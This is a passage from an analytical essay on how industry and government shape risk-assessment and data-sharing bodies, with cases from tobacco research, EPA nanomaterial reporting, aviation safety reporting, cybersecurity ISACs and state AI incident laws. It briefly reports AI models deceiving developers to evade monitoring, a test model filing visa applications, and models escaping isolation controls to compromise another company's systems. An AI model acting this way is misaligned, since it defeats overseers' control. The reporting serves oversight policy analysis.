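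The distortion came mostly from the choice of subjects. The new grants in the clipping included work on whether chemicals and viruses cause cancer in germ-free animals. The list of the committee's research areas that its scientific director published in 1959 began with heredity. These were legitimate questions, and some grants probably produced useful results. But Tobacco Tactics, which is run by critics of the industry, concludes that the committee rarely supported research that might reveal a link between smoking and cancer. Meanwhile, the companies could point to the grants as proof that the question was still open.

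The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Company lawyers also selected "special projects" for it to fund, bypassing the scientific board. The council closed in 1998 under a settlement with the states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had used it to mislead the public about the dangers of smoking.

| Feature | Tobacco committee and council | Health Effects Institute |
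|---|---|---|
| Payers | Cigarette companies | EPA and vehicle makers |
| Directors | Largely company representatives | People with no affiliation to a sponsor |
| Who chose studies | A scientific board, and lawyers for special projects | A research committee, with the board's approval |
| Check on finished studies | Ordinary journal review | A separate review committee |
| Use of the results | Public relations and defence in court | Publication without policy positions |

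The information on the council's directors comes from SNAC, a catalogue of archival records. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, especially as the tobacco companies aimed to protect their sales from the beginning. But the cases do show that giving a scientific board a free choice of grants is not enough, because it can choose well among applications about viruses and heredity while nobody examines cigarettes. The lawyers' projects also show that rules for choosing studies offer little protection if the sponsor can pay for other studies under the same name.

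Industry bodies can be more open about their purpose. The American Chemistry Council's *Long-Range Research Initiative (LRI) Research Strategy 2024-2027* describes a research agenda that "complements ACC's advocacy priorities", so readers of LRI studies at least know who set the research questions.

### Whether equal shares protect a body

Equal shares work best when the two payers want different answers. If vehicle makers had pressed the institute to weaken the reanalysis, EPA would have had a strong reason to expose them. A cigarette company had no fellow member with such a reason to expose it. Equal shares give much less protection when both payers want the same answer or want the question left unstudied.

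Matched funding can also double the loss when one payer cuts its contribution. Suppose the government and industry each give $5 million a year, and neither will give more than the other. If the government cuts its share to $3 million, industry does the same, and the body loses $4 million although the government has saved only $2 million. If industry keeps paying $5 million instead, the body has $8 million, but industry supplies 63% of it. The institute's accounts suggest that its industry sponsors have so far kept paying, though those accounts end before EPA's smaller grant began.

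Neither payer can formally veto a study at the Health Effects Institute, but either could come close to shutting the institute down by declining to renew its funding. The institute has still published findings that hurt each side. The payers' leverage may affect the agenda more than the findings, because dropping a proposal from a draft plan attracts far less attention than dropping a finding from a report.

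The payers' interests may also be moving closer together. The record of EPA's current grant lists clean air among the agency's funding goals, but also "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs". These are broad agency priorities and don't show that anyone has directed the research. The institute still plans to study whether past emission rules worked, as well as pollution from tyres and brakes, which electric cars also produce. In February 2025 it published a study which found that national tailpipe rules had probably improved birth outcomes, a result that car makers wanting looser limits had no reason to welcome. The study also found that local measures against traffic congestion had made little difference to those outcomes.

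## Who controls the data

The Health Effects Institute can pay researchers to measure soot because nobody needs a company's permission to sample the air. A body that assesses a new material or an unreleased AI model is in a weaker position, since the developer may have the only samples and the only test results. Companies may then have a hold over the agenda even if they don't pay for the body or sit on it. This dependence argument has three premises and a conclusion:

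1. The body needs data that only companies hold.
2. Companies supply the data voluntarily.
3. A company can stop supplying data if the findings hurt it.
4. Therefore, the body will favour risks that companies are willing to document.

### Where the argument can fail

Outsiders can sometimes gather the evidence themselves. They can buy a product and test it, and hospitals and accident investigators keep records that no manufacturer controls. This works better for some risks than others. Anyone can buy a tennis racket that contains carbon nanotubes, but they can't learn from it how much nanotube dust the factory's workers breathed.

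Governments can also compel companies to report, but officials often need some evidence of danger first, and the company may hold that evidence. In 2010 GAO described this problem in the American law on toxic chemicals. Before EPA could order tests, it had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. GAO expected EPA to have trouble making either finding for nanomaterials, because little was known about their risks and companies made many of them in small amounts.

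A company that stops sharing data looks suspicious and may provoke a rule that makes sharing compulsory. It also has an interest in preventing disasters at other companies, since passengers may avoid every airline for a while after a crash.

That shared interest is real but may not be enough to make companies share data. In a hypothetical example, ten companies make similar products, and a disaster at any of them would cost each one $1 billion in lost sales. One company has test results that would cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point if it shared them. Sharing is worth $10 million to that company and $100 million to all ten combined. If sharing also exposes the company to $20 million in fines and lawsuits, it will keep the results to itself, even though the industry would gain $80 million overall. A promise of leniency that cut the fines and lawsuits to $5 million would change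 its decision. Companies would not have the same incentive to share data about a slow rise in lung disease that nobody traces to a product, because they would not lose customers.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that the body ranks only the risks it has evidence for. A committee could instead treat missing data as a warning, or publish a list of what companies had failed to supply. The conclusion follows when the body has no other source of data and can't compel companies to provide it, when sharing data harms a company more than it helps, and when the body drops risks that lack evidence. It doesn't require deliberate information capture, because companies can skew the agenda just as much by ignoring a program that offers them nothing.

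### Voluntary reporting on nanomaterials

EPA ran a voluntary program on nanoscale materials that allows a fairly direct test. These materials have structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across, at most about a thousandth as wide as a human hair. A substance can behave differently at this size. Gold, for instance, can turn red and become highly reactive. Some carbon nanotubes resemble asbestos fibres, and GAO cited a study that linked certain long ones to inflammation in the abdomens of mice.

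In January 2008 EPA asked companies to report what they already knew about the nanomaterials they made or used, and invited them to sponsor new tests. It approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). GAO later counted 31 companies and 132 materials.

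To estimate what was missing from the reports, EPA compared them with a commercial database of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products. It identified 91 chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form, and nearly two-thirds of them did not appear in the reports. When EPA counted each size and shape of a chemical separately, it estimated that about 90% were missing. That figure is rough because the database mixed research samples with commercial products, and EPA had to choose a cut-off for deciding which chemicals were on the market. But the gap would still be large if the true figure were 70%.

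Most of the reports described a material's physical properties, its uses and the precautions workers took, but very few included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. The dependence argument predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that companies hid bad results. Small start-ups did much of the work in this field, and many may never have run a toxicity test. Only four companies agreed to take part in the testing program, which EPA took as a sign that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

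Companies also took a risk by volunteering, because they might discover that they had missed a legal duty. The program helped EPA find several companies that should have filed legal notices for their carbon nanotubes and other new forms of carbon.

EPA did not treat the undocumented risks as small. It voluntarily published the size of the gap and said it would consider requiring reporting and testing. This case therefore supports the premises well but the conclusion only partly. EPA knew that it lacked evidence of harm, but it still had little basis for ranking one nanomaterial above another.

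### What happened when reporting became compulsory

The compulsory rule took another eight years. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, complained in early 2009 that EPA had ignored a diverse group that had urged it more than three years earlier to prepare such a rule as a backstop. The White House budget office had been reviewing an early version since November 2010, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. EPA published a proposal in April 2015 and the final rule in January 2017, which took effect that August. At least some of the delay therefore occurred inside the government and is not explained by the companies' control of the data.

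EPA's rule *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) requires companies to report once on each distinct form of a material. They must give EPA the health and safety information they have or can reasonably obtain, but they don't have to run tests. The rule exempts companies with sales below $11 million a year and small quantities for research. Companies don't have to repeat what they reported under the voluntary program.

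EPA received far fewer reports than it had predicted. In 2020 it cut its forecast from 1,043 responses a year to 285, according to its *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* (2020). Its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* records 27 responses in the three years to August 2023 and states that 37 companies had reported since 2017. The forecasts may have been wrong, or the exemptions may have excluded most of the industry, as GAO had warned they might. Some companies may also have ignored the rule.

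Companies submitted more under a different legal duty, which requires anyone who wants to make a chemical that is not on EPA's official list to notify the agency first. EPA can then restrict the chemical's use or require tests. According to the same document, companies have submitted more than 275 nanoscale materials this way since 2005. They have a strong reason to file because they can't legally start production otherwise.

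Britain's voluntary reporting scheme did worse than the American one. The environment department, Defra, opened it in September 2006 and planned to run it for two years. The chairman of the Nanotechnologies Industry Association praised it at the launch, Chemistry World reported in *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. By April 2007 Defra had six submissions, two of them from academics, and expected more (Bergeson 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK’s Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). A year later it had nine, none of which had arrived in the latest quarter (Bergeson 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The association could praise the scheme without taking on the paperwork and scrutiny that participating members faced.

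| Scheme | Duty to report | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, from September 2006 | None | 11 submissions by late 2008 |
| United States, from January 2008 | None | 132 materials from 31 companies |
| US reporting rule, from August 2017 | Once for each form, existing data only | Reports from 37 companies |
| US review of new chemicals, since 2005 | Before production starts | More than 275 nanoscale materials |

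The rows count different things, and the exemptions make the two groups of companies hard to compare. Still, the table gives little evidence that requiring a report is enough to produce the data.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation is the best counterexample to the dependence argument, because pilots and airlines regularly volunteer evidence of their own mistakes. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

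The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a safety reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, has received the reports on the FAA's behalf. NASA cannot punish pilots and has no rules of its own to defend.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants send NASA reports when they see something unsafe. At least two analysts, usually retired pilots or controllers, read each report. They may phone the reporter for details, and they alert the FAA or an airline if the danger is urgent. NASA then removes the names and other identifying details, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and adds the rest to a public database. NASA has received more than two million reports.

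FAA's rules bar it from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. If FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will waive the fine or suspension as long as the violation was not deliberate, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years. The ten companies in the earlier example lacked this leniency. The waiver also affects which reports NASA receives, since people have more reason to report a mistake that FAA might punish than a hazard that breaks no rule. NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens.

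Airlines share data through a separate program that began in 2007. MITRE, a nonprofit company that runs research centers for the government, combines flight recorder data and employee safety reports from more than 40 airlines with FAA radar records. It can then see, for example, that aircraft from many airlines are descending too steeply towards one runway. Each airline can compare itself with the combined figures but can't see a competitor's. FAA receives the combined results, and the agreements forbid it to use the data for punishment. A board of government and industry representatives approves the main studies, so the airlines have a say in how their data is used.

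### How the safety team chose its priorities

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, with one chair from government and one from industry. It began work in the late 1990s, after a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The team first sorted past accidents by type and gave priority to the types that killed the most people, such as crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. Specialists identified the errors and failures that led to each accident and proposed remedies. They scored every remedy by how much risk it would remove and how practical it was, and the team adopted those that scored best.

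This method depended much less on voluntary data than the MITRE program does. Federal investigators examine every fatal airline accident in the United States, can compel evidence, and publish their findings, so no airline could have kept crashes into mountains off the list by declining to document them. Voluntary data became more important later, when there were too few crashes to study.

The FAA and the team say that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Few people dispute that flying became much safer, and the team probably helped a good deal, but it is hard to say how much of the 83% decline was due to its work. Accident rates had been falling for decades as airlines replaced older aircraft. One of the team's most valuable measures was a system that warns pilots of high ground ahead, but some airlines had begun installing it before the team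 recommended it, and the FAA made it compulsory in 2000. Fatal accidents are also so rare that a single crash can change the rate for a year, and there was no comparable country without such a team.

Data sharing has also failed to prevent some disasters. Airlines can't share evidence of a design feature that the manufacturer has not explained to them. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved.

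In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. That March, the National Transportation Safety Board reported 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when airliners and helicopters there were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern, so its inaction can't be explained by companies refusing to share data.

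Aviation has advantages that a new technology may lack. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and a crash is impossible to hide, unlike a slow toxic effect.

### Duties to report AI incidents

California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

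| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
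| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

If an incident in California poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are death or bodily injury caused by somebody stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater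 catastrophic risk. New York's definition is largely the same.

These definitions exclude job losses, gradual harms to users, and incidents with models below the computing threshold. The theft of a model's weights would not have to be reported if nobody was hurt. The first case for the White House task force on AI, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, probably would not qualify either, unless the model had also deceived Anthropic in the way the law describes. Aviation's reporting systems exist largely to collect near misses like these.

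The developer also decides, at least initially, whether an incident has occurred, and it usually holds the only logs that could show otherwise. California protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state another source. But neither law offers developers the kind of leniency the FAA offers pilots, so a developer with a doubtful case has reason to decide it doesn't count. California exempts the reports it receives from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only an anonymous annual summary, starting in 2027.

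Most test results also fall outside the duty to report incidents. If a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, California does not count the deception as an incident. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but they choose the tests and write the summaries themselves.

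## Information-sharing centres in cybersecurity

Banks and water companies have warned each other about cyberattacks for a quarter of a century through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). They do so mostly by choice, whereas AI developers in California are legally required to report serious incidents.

Information-sharing centres in cybersecurity originated in a directive that President Clinton signed in May 1998. Officials feared that cyberattacks could disable power grids and payment systems, most of which belonged to private companies. The directive encouraged these companies to create a centre that would collect reports of attacks, remove sensitive details and share the rest. It suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, as a model, and the centre was to have no regulatory or police role. Clinton left the design to the private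 sector, in consultation with the government, and industries later set up separate centres. Companies therefore had most of the say over which events a centre would record.

### From a report to an alert

Suppose a bank finds intruders in one of its servers. Its security staff send the ISAC the internet addresses the attack came from, a copy of the malicious file and a description of the software flaw that let the intruders in. The ISAC's analysts remove anything that would identify the bank, such as the names of its machines. They check whether other members have seen the same addresses, add advice on blocking the attack and send out an alert.

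Most centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of four markings that limit who may see an alert. Only the people who receive a red alert directly may read it. Recipients may share an amber alert with colleagues who need it and usually with clients, and a green one with the wider security community. Anyone may see an alert marked "clear". WaterISAC, the water industry's centre, put that marking on *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), a notice about a new government programme. The markings have no legal force of their own, so a centre relies mainly on members' fear of losing each other's trust.

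Other banks can start blocking the addresses within minutes, so the intruders may fail at the second bank they try. This is the main benefit of an ISAC, and it doesn't depend on anyone ranking risks correctly.

Government agencies supply warnings too, and they decide which secrets to release. For example, Treasury officials write unclassified versions of intelligence about threats to banks for the financial sector, according to the Intelligence Community inspector general's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). Some company staff can read classified warnings directly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, maintained 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, according to the department's inspector general in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for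 Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

### What a center leaves out

The alert about the bank probably won't mention that its staff had ignored a fix for the flaw for four months, or that the intruders copied the records of 50,000 customers. Both facts would embarrass the bank, and other members don't need them to block the attack.

Such omissions can change which risk looks largest. Suppose a fraud hits 15 members of a center and harms 200 customers at each, or 3,000 in total. A sixteenth member leaves a database open to the internet by mistake and exposes 500,000 customers. The fraud affects more members, but the mistake affects far more customers. The center may never hear about the mistake, because there was no attacker to warn anyone about.

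The federal statute that protects information sharing covers weaknesses in a company's systems and the harm an incident caused, as well as attackers' methods, so the law doesn't require this narrow view. Members leave some of this information out mainly because they pay for the centre, elect its board and want it to defend them. Customers have no seat on the board from which to ask for risks to be counted differently.

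Other rules fill part of the gap. Every American state requires companies to tell people when someone has stolen certain kinds of personal data, and US banks must tell their regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours. An ISAC's narrow agenda does little damage unless officials treat its alerts as a ranking of cyber risks to the public rather than a list of current attacks.

### The legal protection and its expiry date

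A company's lawyers may want to keep an attack quiet because customers might sue, a regulator might impose a fine, or a journalist might obtain the report from a government agency. Competitors who exchange information also have to worry about antitrust law.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability for sharing that follows its terms, and such sharing does not violate antitrust law. The Act also exempts information companies give the federal government from public records requests. Regulators can't base enforcement on that information, though they may use it when writing security rules. Companies are also protected when they share only with each other, as Lawfare explains, so the Act covers an ISAC's ordinary work.

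In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The inspectors general who reviewed the Act knew of no harm to anyone's privacy in 2023 or 2024. This is fairly weak evidence, since a customer whose details reached an agency unnecessarily would probably never find out.

The Act gives companies less reason to admit mistakes than the FAA's waiver of penalties gives pilots. A bank that shares information about an attack can still be penalised if its regulator independently discovers that the bank ignored a fix. The Act also doesn't make companies liable for staying silent, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Authorizes Cybersecurity Information Sharing And Other Cybersecurity Measures*.

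Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025. It lapsed for about six weeks that autumn and again briefly in early 2026 (CNAS, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September, in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, that the latest extension runs until December 11, 2026. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on how officials deal with social media companies. The main obstacle is therefore a dispute about free speech, which has little to do with the Act's usefulness against hackers.

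### Private councils and their replacement

Companies face a different legal problem when they meet government officials to agree on priorities, because a group that gives joint advice must normally follow the rules on charters and open meetings in the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA).

DHS avoided those requirements with the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which it exempted from FACA using a power Congress had given it. Companies in each sector formed one council and the relevant agencies formed another. The two could develop joint recommendations in private, as HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* describes. The arrangement lasted nearly two decades.

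Secrecy had a sensible purpose, because public discussion of weak points in the water supply would help attackers. But it would also have hidden any pressure from a company that wanted officials to rank an expensive problem low. Outsiders could not compare the council's formal agenda with what its members discussed, so its public record is of little use for testing whether capture occurred.

DHS ended the council in March 2025. Its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), came at the start of July 2026. It has sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). These councils give group advice to the homeland security secretary through CISA's director. Discussions are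 again private, as AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* reports. The government therefore decided when this forum closed and when it reopened, whatever influence companies had inside it.

### The collapse of an automated service

CISA also runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing. A participant's computers send it technical signs of an attack, known as indicators, and the service passes them to other participants almost immediately. It also shares defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking a malicious file. Many ISACs and companies have used it, along with federal agencies and foreign partners.

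| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In 2024 the inspector general examined why participation in CISA's threat-sharing service fell between 2020 and 2022. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* quotes the main explanation, that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. The agency had stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explaining why. One major organisation discovered the service only through its own research. Investigators repeatedly tried and failed to interview CISA's senior executives about the decision to stop promoting it, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog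 says*.

But the pause can't explain most of the loss, because participation had already fallen from 304 to 150 by 2021, and only 15 more participants left the following year. Weak recruitment before the pause may be the cause, but the published figures don't show why so many left at once.

The number of indicators fell by 93% because one federal agency, which had been supplying about nine million a year, stopped over unspecified security concerns about transferring its data. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would probably have been below two million.

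One participant could therefore change the total roughly tenfold while the number of attacks stayed the same. An official who used these totals to judge whether the threat was growing would mostly be measuring who had joined. The platform also has a great deal of influence over the contents, even without trying, because its customers' problems make up most of what everyone else sees. If those customers are mainly large offices, attacks on hospital equipment or water pumps may look rarer than they are.

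The 2015 Act was in force throughout the decline, so legal protection alone was not enough to keep participants. A government agency, not a company, caused the largest loss of data by withholding it, and the service depended on that agency's goodwill as well as the companies'.

DHS OIG later asked 135 participants for their views and got replies from only ten, all private organisations. Those interviewed found the service useful, but participants who had lost interest in it were probably less likely to reply.

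### A levy and a membership fee

The electricity industry's center, the E-ISAC, has steadier funding. It is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid. NERC collects a levy from electricity suppliers, mostly in proportion to how much power their customers use, and federal regulators approve its US budget. A utility that dislikes an alert therefore can't punish the center by withholding its share.

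Utilities worried instead that NERC would use their reports to penalise them. NERC therefore keeps the E-ISAC separate from its enforcement staff. The separation protects candid reporting, but the people who write and enforce the standards may not hear about a fault known to the center. A NERC standard partly makes up for this. Since 2021, it has required operators of the more important grid systems to report certain attacks, and some failed attempts, to both the E-ISAC and the federal government.

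The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, had no levy to rely on when CISA ended its agreement with the ISAC's parent, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, in 2025. The ISAC turned to paid membership, while CISA offered governments grants, free tools and direct help instead, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026).

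Paid membership makes the centre less dependent on the federal government and more dependent on the governments that can afford to join. Those with the weakest defences may be the first to leave. In a 2024 survey of local governments that StateScoop cites, 80% had fewer than five dedicated security employees. If small towns drop out, the centre will receive fewer reports from them and could give their problems lower priority without anyone intending it.

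In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot with OpenAI that includes the Multi-State ISAC. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find and confirm weaknesses in their systems and decide which to fix first. This could greatly help a county with one overworked technician, but it also gives a supplier's product a role in ranking risks, perhaps including the risks of using AI. The pilot's organisers could check whether the model's rankings favour OpenAI by having human specialists rank the same weaknesses without seeing the model's answers. So far there is no public evidence of such bias.

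### Which effects have appeared

Much of the debate about these changes concerns expected harm. The best public account of what has happened since the Act first expired comes from Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting.

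| Change | Reported so far | Feared or suspected |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's lapses and short renewals | Little change in sharing, in Daniel's view | Companies share less, or never start |
| End of the partnership council | More than a year without its replacement | A slower joint response to a major attack |
| End of the Multi-State ISAC's federal agreement | Loss of federal money and a turn to paid membership | More successful attacks on small governments |
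| Cuts at CISA | Fewer alerts and less help for operators | Failure to cope with a national crisis |

Daniel's observation seriously weakens the claim that sharing depends on the Act. The 35 business groups that wrote to Congress in November 2026 argued that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. But the lapses were short, and lawyers may have let sharing continue because they expected Congress to restore the protection. A lapse of several years could have a much larger effect. Daniel also runs an established group whose members already trust each other, so he would be less likely than most to notice reluctance among newcomers.

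He was more definite about the government's side. CISA was issuing fewer alerts, and NIST had begun adding explanatory details to only some of the software flaws it catalogues. He attributed both changes to reduced staff and funding. CISA has lost about a third of its workforce under President Trump, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026).

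JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy were among the founders of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026, as some operators lost faith in federal help. Geller (2026) reports in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that the alliance's biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. These firms have the staff to do this well, but a plan they lead may cover a payment system failure in more detail than a failure at a rural clinic.

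### AI developers as members and as sources of risk

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share warnings about AI security threats among essential industries. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

A year later the White House announced a coordination group in which leading AI developers and providers of essential services share the software vulnerabilities they have found, so that they can coordinate repairs and avoid duplicating work. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that developers of open-source models take part, but the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did not say which ones. Outsiders therefore can't check whose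 products or interests the group represents.

Such a group is needed because advanced models can find flaws faster than a hospital or a power company can repair them. AI developers also have good reasons to cooperate, since reporting a flaw in somebody else's software does them little harm and shows how capable their models are. Disclosing a failure in their own safeguards, however, could drive customers away.

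Anonymising alerts is harder for AI than for banking. A bank that reports an intrusion is usually the victim of an outsider, but an AI developer's own model may be the intruder. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 its models got around isolation controls during internal tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If both companies belonged to an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), one member would need a warning about another member's product. Anonymising that warning might remove the most useful facts, namely which model was involved and how it escaped.

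OpenAI disclosed the incident, so an embarrassing failure won't necessarily stay hidden. But an AI-ISAC that copied the usual design could easily spend most of its time on threats to developers. Daniel thinks the 2015 Act already covers much of what AI requires, and he gives the "distillation attack", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, as an example of something worth adding. Such attacks are a legitimate worry, but they mainly harm the developer.

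In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, alongside the 16 existing sectors, and to put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) explains that designation can bring free security services and tailored threat intelligence. The proposal covers model weights, data centers, chips and the systems that developers use to evaluate models. Designation would help protect these assets from attackers, but the remit that officials gave the sector's lead agency would determine whether it also addressed the risks AI poses to the public.

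On November 12, 2026, members of the White House task force on AI discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without fearing legal consequences. They also discussed standards for developers' reports of safety incidents. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, describes these as ideas under discussion and reports no new rule or legal protection yet.

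CISA has had no visible part in the White House AI task force. The agency was absent when Trump announced the task force in October, although the group's job includes coordinating the government's dealings with critical infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, CISA was still absent from public discussions of the task force's work. Experts said the group could struggle to work with those operators as a result (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA officials may be advising the task force privately. The new ANCHOR-CI councils send their recommendations through CISA's director, so a water company's concerns about AI may go to an agency with no public role in choosing the task force's priorities.

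## When the government controls the body

In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed every member of its Cyber Safety Review Board, whose officials and company experts had been investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. Two months later, DHS closed its private council on critical infrastructure. There is no public evidence that a company asked for either decision.

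Officials control a body politically when they direct its findings or agenda, but some direction is part of what voters elect a government to provide. That direction is legitimate when officials choose the questions and make the decisions openly and lawfully, and leave the factual answers to the body. A minister may openly ask a committee to study floods before earthquakes, or read its report and decide to accept the danger, and voters can judge that choice. But if the committee estimates that a dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each year, winning an election doesn't entitle the minister to make it report 1 in 100,000.

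Officials have at least five tools for controlling a body, and each also has ordinary uses.

| Tool | How officials can misuse it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose members whose conclusions they can predict | The body lacked some expertise |
| Dismissal | End an inquiry, or frighten the next members | New governments often want new advisers |
| Choice of cases | Send the body to investigate something that can't embarrass them | Another case is more urgent |
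| Delay | Hold a report until it can no longer affect a decision | Lawyers are checking it for secrets |
| Non-publication | Hide an unwelcome finding | Publication would help attackers |

Dismissals usually make the news, but the government's other means of control can be hard to detect. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the White House budget office's long review of EPA's nanomaterials rule was obstruction or ordinary slowness. Informal requests, such as the one for staff of CAISI, the American AI testing institute, to report to a White House office, can be even harder to detect.

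### Officials and executives on one board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021 to study major cyberattacks, much as the National Transportation Safety Board studies plane crashes. When DHS announced the members in February 2022, eight were government officials and seven came from outside government, including employees of Google, Microsoft, Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Robert Silvers of DHS chaired the board, and Heather Adkins of Google was his deputy.

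The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) exempted the board from FACA's requirements, including those for open meetings and balanced membership, because the board's work was sensitive.

Silvers told Lawfare that private members served as individuals and could not tell their employers what they learned. They had to disclose all their assets, shares and sources of income to DHS. Members with a conflict of interest could withdraw from a whole review or, according to CISA (2024), from the part that affected them.

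The board could not compel anyone to give it evidence. The Biden administration asked Congress to give the board subpoena power, without success. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, supported the idea at a Senate hearing. He argued that subpoenas would help in complex cases where a company had a profit motive for protecting information.

### The report on Microsoft

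In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft digital key to forge login credentials and get into the email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

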